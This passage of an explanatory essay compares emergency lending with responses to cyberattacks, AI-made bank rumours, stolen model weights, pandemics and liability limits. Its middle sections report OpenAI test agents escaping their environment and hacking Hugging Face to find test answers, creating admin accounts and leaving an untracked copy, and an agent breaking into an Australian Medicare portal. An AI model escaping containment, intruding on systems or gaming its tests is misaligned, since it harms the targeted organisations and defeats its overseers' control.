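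JLR had not borrowed any of the loan when Not Ltd's *Government under fire as Jaguar Land Rover leaves £1.5bn state-backed loan untouched* appeared, so none of the money had reached its suppliers. Some suppliers accused ministers of misleading the public about how much help they had given. JLR began a scheme in October to pay qualifying suppliers early, but it did not use the guaranteed loan to fund it.

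There is no good evidence that the unused guarantee changed how the banks of JLR's suppliers behaved. It might have persuaded a supplier's bank that JLR would be able to pay, and a guarantee can work without being used, as Draghi's promise to buy government bonds did. But Draghi addressed the investors who were selling, whereas this guarantee protected a bank that lent to JLR and gave the suppliers no claim.

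At first, JLR could not pay some of its suppliers because its computers were down, so more cash would not have sped up those payments. Autocar reports that JLR began paying them again after restoring some systems, before the government announced the guarantee.

Suppose a supplier sells JLR £1 million of parts a week and waits eight weeks for payment. When the factories stop, JLR owes it £8 million, which it can collect once JLR's payment system works. But if JLR orders nothing for five weeks, the supplier also loses £5 million of sales. Its income falls about two months later, and it may need a loan then, even though the computers are running again. If its wages and rent cost £400,000 a week, it pays £2 million during the stoppage with no sales to cover it. Later orders may make up some of this loss, but a loan only spreads it over time.

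The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Lending through JLR would have spared officials from assessing thousands of small firms, but it provided no money unless JLR chose to borrow. A better design would have let suppliers borrow directly against invoices that JLR had approved, and offered grants to those that would otherwise fail because of lost sales.

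### Whether AI-made rumours would move deposits

AI could also create a demand for cash without damaging any computer, because it makes false stories cheap to produce. In February 2025, the British research firm Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published an experiment in which they used AI to create fake headlines claiming that customers' money was unsafe, and memes that joked about a bank's security problems. They polled 500 British bank customers who saw such material, and 33.6 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money, while another 27.2 percent said they were somewhat likely to.

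The two firms combined such answers with average bank balances and the price of social media advertising. They estimated that £10 spent on adverts could lead customers to move as much as £1 million of deposits.

In a random sample of 500 people, the figure of 33.6 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Whether people would do what they said is a much bigger uncertainty. The solvent bank in the earlier example, which owes its depositors 100, can lose up to 35 without outside help before fire-sale losses make it insolvent. Suppose all its depositors have equal balances and see the false story:

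| Who withdraws | Deposits lost | Result without outside help |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten of those who said they were likely to | 6 | The bank pays from its cash |
| Only those who said extremely likely | 34 | The bank sells loans at a loss and just survives |
| Everyone who said extremely or somewhat likely | 61 | The bank fails |

Many people who tell a survey that they would withdraw their money probably wouldn't do it, because they would first have to open another account, move their regular payments or check whether deposit insurance already covers them. But the survey could also understate the danger, because a real rumour might come with messages from friends and pictures of queues. The estimate about advertising is weaker still, because it assumes that people scrolling past an advert would react like people whom a researcher had asked to look at it.

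Past cases suggest that rumours do most harm to banks that already have problems. In May 2019, a few months after Metro Bank admitted to a serious accounting error, false WhatsApp messages led customers to queue at some of its London branches, where several wanted to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The bank survived. Few of the historical runs that Correia and colleagues traced to false rumours ended in the bank's failure.

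*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, by Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), studied the American bank runs of March 2023. Banks that Twitter users had discussed a lot before the panic lost more of their stock market value during it. The effect was stronger at banks with large losses on their bonds and many uninsured deposits. The economists accounted for those two weaknesses, but this doesn't prove that the messages caused all of the extra losses, since people also talk more about banks in trouble.

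If a false story starts a run on a sound bank, emergency lending should work as well as it does in any other panic, whoever wrote the story. But the central bank still needs to know whether the bank is sound, because a rumour may be partly true. A bank that has lost money could blame disinformation for its run, much as Overend & Gurney blamed its depositors.

### Faster runs and automatic lending

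The AI systems that banks and funds may use to manage their own cash could also speed up a crisis, according to *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability* (2024), by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. In a crisis, each institution can keep lending, which earns a profit if the others stay calm, or it can withdraw. If withdrawing is the better choice, the first to leave loses the least, so a system built to make money will leave as quickly as possible. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

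If the example bank loses 5 of its deposits a day, officials have a week before withdrawals reach 35, but if it loses 5 every ten minutes, they have 70 minutes. Silicon Valley Bank, which lost a quarter of its deposits in a day, was between the two. The Federal Reserve needs approvals before it can lend to businesses other than banks, and getting them might take longer than the run.

Similarity among AI systems may be a problem in addition to speed. Rochet and Vives's model has a single outcome only while fund managers trust their own, slightly different estimates. If they all use AI systems trained on the same data, their estimates may be nearly identical, and a small piece of news might then determine whether they all stay or all run.

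Danielsson and Uthemann propose lending facilities that open automatically when the market meets preset conditions. They compare this with short-term interest rates, which usually stay near a central bank's target because traders know the bank will step in if rates move away from it. If AI systems know that the central bank will act once prices fall by a certain amount, they have no reason to pursue strategies that profit only if prices fall further. The facility might then rarely have to lend.

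Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed a related rule in *The End of Alchemy* (2016), with central banks acting as a "pawnbroker for all seasons". Banks would hand over collateral in normal times, when the central bank would also set the haircuts. Each bank would have to hold enough cash and pledged collateral to cover all its deposits and other short-term debts. The example bank would pass with a 10 percent haircut. With a 20 percent haircut it would fall 8 short, so it would have to find more capital or long-term funding before any panic began.

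A low market price can reflect either a panic or bad loans, so a rule based only on prices could automatically trigger a loan to an insolvent bank. The slower creditors would then bear the loss. In a run by AI systems, the fastest creditors would be the institutions with the best software.

Traders may also exploit a published rule. If they know that the central bank will lend generously once an index falls by 10 percent, and it has already fallen by 9, they may sell to push it down the last percentage point. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a poorly designed facility would invite such behaviour and encourage recklessness. They still oppose keeping the rule secret, because it can calm people only if they know about it.

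Another objection is that triggers can go off by mistake. If each of 100 banks has its own trigger, and each gives a false alarm on one trading day in a thousand, the central bank would get about 25 false alarms in a year of 250 trading days. That would be tolerable if each alarm led to an overnight loan on good collateral, but not if each led to a government guarantee. An attacker might also feed in false prices to set off a trigger, or to stop it from responding to a real run.

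These objections apply more strongly to automatic guarantees and bond purchases than to King's version, in which officials examine the collateral before the crisis. It would make sense to automate overnight secured loans and have people decide whether to extend them. They would still have to work fast, but they would have until the next morning.

### Attacks that stop payments

In 2026 the IMF warned that cyberattacks could damage confidence in the financial system, and US officials met that April to discuss advanced AI models and bank security. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 had found no major run caused by a cyberattack, but it did find modest and fairly persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks on them. These withdrawals are better evidence of how depositors react than a survey, because they are actual movements of money.

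In *Cyber Runs* (2019), Darrell Duffie of Stanford University and Joshua Younger, then at JPMorgan, examined what would happen if large creditors withdrew their money from a bank after a cyberattack. They studied 12 of the most important American financial institutions and concluded that each had enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a fairly extreme run by these creditors. The institutions could also borrow from the Federal Reserve.

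But a loan does not help a bank that cannot send payments. Duffie and Younger therefore suggested a simple emergency bank for payments, which would stay dormant in normal times and take over essential payments if a large bank's systems failed.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, uses records of real payments between banks to estimate how one bank's failure to send payments would affect the others. If one of the five most active banks could receive money but not send any, 38 percent of the payment network would be impaired on average. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, the missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output.

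Suppose a large bank normally pays the other banks 40 a day and receives 40 from them, and the others hold 25 in cash. If the large bank's computers stop sending payments, the other banks pay it their 25 and still owe it 15. The central bank can lend them that 15 and get it back when the large bank's payments resume. The large bank doesn't need a loan, because it is holding the other banks' cash.

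The Bank of New York was in the opposite position in 1985, when it was accumulating bonds and running out of cash. Officials who remembered only that precedent might offer a loan to the bank with the broken computers when other banks needed it instead.

### When nobody knows who owes what

The hardest case for a lender is an attack that corrupts a bank's records. Suppose an intruder alters the accounts of the solvent example bank so that its computers show 115 owed to depositors instead of the true 100, and nobody knows which balances contain the false 15. If the central bank lends freely and the holders of the false balances withdraw first, the bank pays out 15 it never owed. Its net worth falls from 10 to minus 5, so emergency lending has helped make a solvent bank insolvent.

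The bank's loan records may be wrong too. The central bank then can't be sure whether the 90 in loans exists, who has to repay it, or whether another lender already has a claim on it. A haircut of 10 or even 30 percent is meant to cover a fall in the collateral's price, and it gives little protection if the loans don't exist. The Bank of New York's database was also damaged, but the Fed could see the bonds in its own system. King's scheme would offer some of the same protection if the central bank made separate copies of the loan records when it accepted the collateral.

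A government could instead guarantee whatever balances the restored records show. It would not need to know the amounts immediately, and depositors might stay calm if they believed a clean copy existed. American banks created a non-profit, Sheltered Harbor, to ensure that such copies exist. Its members save protected copies of customer accounts every night in a standard format that another institution could use.

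However, the latest copy of a bank's accounts may also be corrupted. The attackers were inside Change Healthcare's systems for nine days before they revealed themselves. If an intruder secretly altered a bank's accounts for that long, the last reliable copy could be nine days old. Engineers would then have to reconstruct the payments made since then from the records of other banks, shops and employers, and some transactions between two customers of the same bank might leave no outside record.

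Customers would need money before that work was finished. The bank could let each of them withdraw up to a fifth of their balance in the last clean copy, using central bank cash if necessary. It would overpay only customers whose true balance had since fallen by more than four-fifths. If those customers had held 2 of the 100 in deposits, the overpayments could not exceed a fifth of that, or 0.4, which the bank's net worth of 10 would cover. The government could guarantee that loss.

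A fifth of a balance would buy most families food for a week or two, but it might not cover a company's monthly payroll. The bank could raise the limit for employers that proved what they owed their staff, but it would have to check those claims by hand. It would also have to keep the attacker out of the new system, or the provisional payments would be based on corrupted records too.

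## Harm that no loan can reverse, and what spending can still do

Engineers can rebuild a bank's corrupted records if somebody kept a clean copy, and a loan lets customers wait for the repair. But waiting does not help if a secret has leaked or a patient has died. Stolen files, AI agents running uncontrolled on other people's computers, and an infectious disease all do not meet the conditions for emergency lending, and in each case officials lack something other than cash.

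### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose thieves copy a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte. The model is one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could move it in about 13 minutes. The lab still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and whoever has a copy can make more at almost no cost.

The lab cannot buy back copies from holders it does not know about, and buying them back from known holders would be unreliable. Suppose it pays ten holders to delete the model, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten delete it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If even one holder keeps a copy, the other nine payments are wasted. UnitedHealth's ransom payment for stolen medical records failed after a single affiliate of the hackers kept a copy.

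In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. No one has shown that the leak did great harm, and Meta gave away a successor that July, but a much more capable model would be just as hard to recall.

The owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it, but a lab cannot do the same with stolen model weights, because the thieves can run the model without the lab's permission.

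After such a theft, the defenders need time. Thieves may take weeks to find enough chips and learn to run the model, and its advantage will shrink as other people's models improve. Suppose the thieves need 30 days to start using it to attack software, and software companies need 25 days to fix the flaws it could find. If the lab discovers the theft on the first day and warns everyone, the fixes are ready in time. If it takes 20 days to notice, the thieves can attack for 15 days before the fixes are ready.

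### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by METR, an AI research institute, that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

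A bank run stops when depositors decide that their money is safe. These agents were not reacting to Hugging Face's finances or to what its customers believed, so confidence could not have stopped them, and somebody had to find them and shut them down.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, its on-call staff investigated another alert and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they took a compromised internal service offline, but hacking tests resumed two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

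By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to remove the intruder, rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials. They also worked out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models for this, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran an openly available model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

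Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready beforehand. Preparing one costs little compared with the damage it could prevent, but money alone would not have supplied it on the night of the attack. The company also needed people who already knew its systems, and a new employee, however well paid, would have taken time to learn them.

OpenAI had to find and stop its own agents. It says its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, in the first hours of 20 July, and it had locked down the weights of the models involved by 23 July. Six days later it found and shut down one more version of the model. A company that can lose track of a copy inside its own network during an emergency will have much more trouble with copies outside it.

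The agents also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and new credentials cannot undo that. Hugging Face at least knows who took the code, and OpenAI has more reason than a criminal gang to delete it. But the agents passed some of their results through public websites, so OpenAI may not be able to account for every copy of the information the agents took.

### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

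A second incident did less damage but took far longer to become known. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of it almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents tabled in Parliament.

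| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident during a review of past tests | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |

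OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government decided to move the data to a better-protected website.

No one in this case was short of money. About a third of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the break-in and needed to tell the right person. If the agent had taken patient records or damaged the system, officials would have lost 29 days in which to limit the harm.

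Responders also need access to the affected machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines could pay for the repairs but still cancelled thousands of flights while they waited. Responders trying to recall a deployed model or contain self-spreading software would likewise be able to stop it only on machines they could reach.

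### An infection passes between people who feel safe

A pathogen released with the help of AI would spread like any other, through contact between infected and susceptible people. Suppose each case causes three more and each round of infection takes five days. One case then leads to 729 new cases in the sixth round, after 30 days, and about 531,000 in the twelfth, after 60. If people halve their contacts from the start, so that each case causes 1.5 more, the twelfth round has about 130 new cases.

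Beliefs affect these numbers only by changing what people do. Fear can even slow an epidemic if it keeps people at home, and money can help them stay there. A worker with paid sick leave can afford to stay away from colleagues. But this is public spending, which the government does not expect the worker to repay.

Hospitals also need staff and equipment, and there may not be enough of either at any price. In March 2020, American states were competing for the same ventilators. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared it to bidding on eBay against the 49 other states. When the supply is fixed, spending more determines who gets the machines and raises the price for everyone.

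On 8 April the federal government ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489 million. The company had to convert a car-parts factory, and it finished the order at the end of August. New York's first wave had peaked in April. The order was still reasonable, since nobody knew how bad later waves would be, but it could not help patients already in hospital when the government placed it.

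### What compensation leaves out

Compensation moves a loss from the victim to somebody else. If a thief steals a car and the insurer buys the owner an identical one, the owner is no worse off, but society has lost whatever the insurer spent. A payment to the family of someone who died in an epidemic may keep the family in their home, but it cannot bring the person back.

Philip Cook and Daniel Graham analysed such losses in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (1977). They called something irreplaceable if no market sells an equivalent, and their examples range from a family heirloom to a child's life. They compared the most a person would pay to avoid the loss, which they called the ransom, with the compensation that would leave the person as well off after the loss as before. Both equal the price of an ordinary good, but for an irreplaceable one the compensation can be much larger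 than the ransom, because what someone can pay is limited by what they own.

Suppose a woman's satisfaction with her life is 100 − 1000/W while she is healthy, where W is her wealth in thousands of dollars. A permanent injury would reduce her satisfaction by 20.

| | Wealth of 100 | Wealth of 1,000 | Unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Injured | 70 | 79 | 80 |

She now has 100 and is healthy, so her satisfaction is 90. She would pay up to about 67 to avoid an injury that was otherwise certain, because with the remaining 33 her satisfaction would be 70, the same as if she were injured and kept everything. But once she is injured, no payment can bring her back to 90, because even unlimited wealth would get her only to 80.

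The example also shows why demand for insurance is a poor measure of harm. She would pay nearly 2 to remove a 1 percent chance of the injury, but she would buy no insurance against the injury itself, even at a fair price, because in this example an extra dollar is worth no more to her after the injury than before. She would still want cover for medical bills and lost wages, since those reduce her wealth. Cook and Graham show more generally that people who value an irreplaceable thing more as they get richer will sensibly buy less insurance than would fully compensate them for losing it.

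Money can compensate for some privacy breaches and injuries. Many people would accept a modest sum for the leak of an old email address, for example. But for losses such as death, severe disability and the exposure of secrets that could endanger someone's life, preventing the harm is worth far more than any settlement afterwards.

### When the bill is larger than anyone can pay

Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, which should also encourage companies to be careful. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription firm, suffered a cyberattack that exposed the information of about 12.9 million people. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the breach eventually forced the firm into administration, a form of insolvency proceeding. Compensating each person just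 A$100 would have cost about A$1.29 billion.

The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and a 1 percent chance of causing damage of 10,000. The expected damage is 100, but the company can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is 1. Spending 20 to halve the risk would save the public 50 on average but the company only 0.5, so a company that cares only about its own money will not do it.

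A large lab can pay much larger claims than MediSecure could, and it can buy insurance. But insurers depend on disasters striking different customers at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1 percent chance of losing 100 in any given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 1,000 in a typical year and almost never pays more than 2,000. If all the companies rely on the same AI model and one fault strikes them together, the average cost is the same, but about once in a century the insurer has to pay 100,000.

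An epidemic is at least as bad for insurers, because it strikes many of their customers at once. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At that value, a disease that killed a million Americans would do $10 trillion of damage, while the country's property and liability insurers hold a surplus of roughly $1 trillion. The federal government could promise more. It did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress limited the airlines' liability and created a public fund that paid about $7 billion to victims and their families. But a government pays by taxing or borrowing from a country that the same disaster has damaged, and creating money does not replace missing workers.

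Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would award extra damages for that risk. The company would then pay while it still could, and would have a reason to be careful before anything worse happened. But courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, with little evidence.

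The Medicare incident shows how far current law is from this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The government has since accepted a review's recommendations to create a new regulator and require companies to report AI incidents within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. That could save weeks in the next case at very little cost.

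### Money paid too late

Spending can sometimes help stop these emergencies. Hospitals, laboratories and security teams all need paying, and a government that spends enough can buy vaccines, hire experts and build factories. Three public-health programmes help show when this works.

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if a serious outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. The World Bank would then give that money to poor countries. The aim was to have cash ready before an emergency instead of collecting donations during one.

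A coronavirus payout required that at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, that deaths had reached set levels in more than one country, and that cases were still increasing. COVID-19 met these conditions in April 2020. On 27 April the World Bank allocated the maximum of $195.84 million, including money from related contracts, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. By then, more than 200,000 people worldwide had died, according to official counts.

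If infections double every week, a 12-week wait multiplies them by 4,096. The same few million dollars spent on testing and contact tracing would have achieved much more at the beginning. The bonds had earlier paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few people had died in a second country, though a separate World Bank cash fund helped there.

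Investors wanted strict conditions so they would not lose money over a small outbreak. These conditions made the bonds easier to sell but defeated their purpose, since the best time to spend is while an outbreak is still small. A health agency with its own budget could act on a suspicion and accept that it would often be wrong.

### What Warp Speed bought

Operation Warp Speed is the best evidence for the objection. The US government announced this vaccine programme on 15 May 2020 and had committed about $18 billion to it by the end of the year. American regulators authorised their first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years.

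The money saved time mainly by paying companies to do steps in parallel that they would normally do in sequence. A company usually waits for trial results before it builds a factory, because most of that investment is wasted if the vaccine fails. The government took on this risk and backed six main candidates. If each had an even chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would work was 98 percent. Sanofi's and Novavax's vaccines arrived much later than planned, but by then the country already had others.

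Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, did not take government money to develop it, but the government had agreed in advance to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded. The programme therefore deserves more credit for the supply of vaccines than for the first discovery.

Operation Warp Speed also relied on work that no emergency budget could have produced in a few months. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus a vaccine should target. Companies had spent more than a decade developing the mRNA method that Pfizer and Moderna used. Moderna had designed its vaccine in January and was testing it on volunteers by 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began. HIV researchers did not have such a good starting point, and governments have spent billions of dollars since the 1980s without getting a vaccine.

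Even this programme could not buy everything quickly. It aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020 but reached fewer than 3 million, partly because state health departments lacked the staff and plans to give the doses they had received. The $18 billion was an excellent use of public money because the vaccines went on to prevent a great many deaths, but they came too late for the more than 300,000 Americans who had died by mid-December.

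### The promise that released a vaccine in 1976

Sometimes a financial risk holds back a response that already exists. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Manufacturers began making the vaccine, but their insurers refused to cover claims for side effects, and the companies would not supply it without cover.

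Congress ended the standoff in August with a law that made the federal government the defendant in such claims. The government could still recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer. Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine within about ten weeks.

This indemnity worked much like a guarantee in a bank run. The factories and the vaccine existed, and only fear of a large bill kept them out of use. The promise removed that fear within days, at no immediate cost.

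The epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Around 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million. Most people recover from the disorder, but some of the payments were for permanent disability or death.

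The insurers' caution turned out to be reasonable, and the indemnity made it easier to go ahead with a programme the country did not need. Officials could not have known that in August, but they could have made the vaccine and stored it until the disease began to spread, as some experts suggested at the time. The indemnity would still have been useful if the disease had spread.

### Paying a company to switch off its model

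A similar promise might persuade an AI lab to switch off a dangerous model quickly. Suppose a lab suspects that criminals are using its best model to attack hospitals. Switching the model off for a month would cost the lab revenue, and its customers might move to a rival. If the government promised to cover part of the loss, the lab would have less reason to wait for proof.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic withdrew two advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in June 2026 while it reworked their safeguards. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. If the two models supplied a fifth of that, which is only an assumption, a four-week suspension would have affected about $500 million of sales. The real loss would be smaller if many customers switched to Anthropic's other models. A government could easily afford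 to cover such a loss to prevent a serious attack.

When bird flu infects a flock, the US Department of Agriculture pays the farmer for birds that officials order destroyed. The payment encourages farmers to report illness before it spreads to neighbouring farms. But the department found that it was paying some farms for repeated outbreaks, and in December 2024 it began requiring certain farms to pass a hygiene inspection before they could receive compensation again.

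A government that orders a lab to withdraw a model probably has no legal duty to compensate it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court let Virginia order the destruction of cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without compensating the owners for the trees' value. Under that ruling, a lab would have a weak claim if its model was harming others, but its claim might be stronger if the model turned out to be harmless. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it does not provide for compensation.

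Most proposals concern the power to act. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers, including temporary restrictions on AI operations, that would take effect automatically under preset conditions and be subject to court review. It also wants developers to build in a way to shut systems down. These measures seem more urgent than payment because a government that can order a shutdown does not have to bargain with the company first. But a lab that is sure to lose money may still hide early evidence of danger, and payment could make this less likely.

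A payment scheme would need conditions like those for poultry. It should cover only part of the lost profit and pay nothing to a company that concealed the problem or caused it through carelessness. The company should also have to report promptly and let inspectors see what happened. Otherwise a company might release a risky model knowing that taxpayers would cover its losses if it had to withdraw the model.

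Customers without a tested replacement for the lab's model may need more help than the lab, and paying the lab does not give them a replacement. If the model has been stolen, the thieves can keep running their copy on their own machines after the lab shuts it down.

### When spending can catch up

Spending worked best in these cases when the useful thing already existed or was mostly prepared. Vaccine research gave Warp Speed its starting point, and the factories were already running in 1976. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although the disease no longer exists in nature. Health workers could start using that vaccine as soon as an outbreak was confirmed.

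The response also has to grow faster than the harm. Suppose a hostile program has infected 100 computers and the number doubles every day. Once responders start work, they clean 1,000 computers each day, and the number still infected then doubles.

| Work starts after | Infected at the start | With 1,000 cleaned a day | With 2,000 cleaned a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1,600 | Gone in three days | Gone in one day |
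| 5 days | 3,200 | Grows out of control | Gone in three days |
| 6 days | 6,400 | Grows out of control | Grows out of control |

A team that starts after four days succeeds, but the same team would fail if it started a day later. Doubling the team gains only one extra day, and by the eighth day success would require a team more than twelve times the original size. In practice, the program would eventually run out of vulnerable computers, and responders might find a way to clean all the infected ones at once. Until then, spending money to start a day earlier does as much good as spending it on twice as many people.

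A government has more time to respond when harm grows slowly. If the infections doubled every month, it could spend several weeks hiring and training a team and still catch up. For the same reason, a ventilator order that takes five months to fill can make sense for a long epidemic even if it arrives too late for the first wave.

AI may be shortening the time defenders have to respond. HeadTopics quotes Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Those figures are a politician's summary, and the gap must vary widely between flaws. But Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw in its portal after OpenAI emailed a warning. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, although the agency's security centre had analysts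 on duty day and night.
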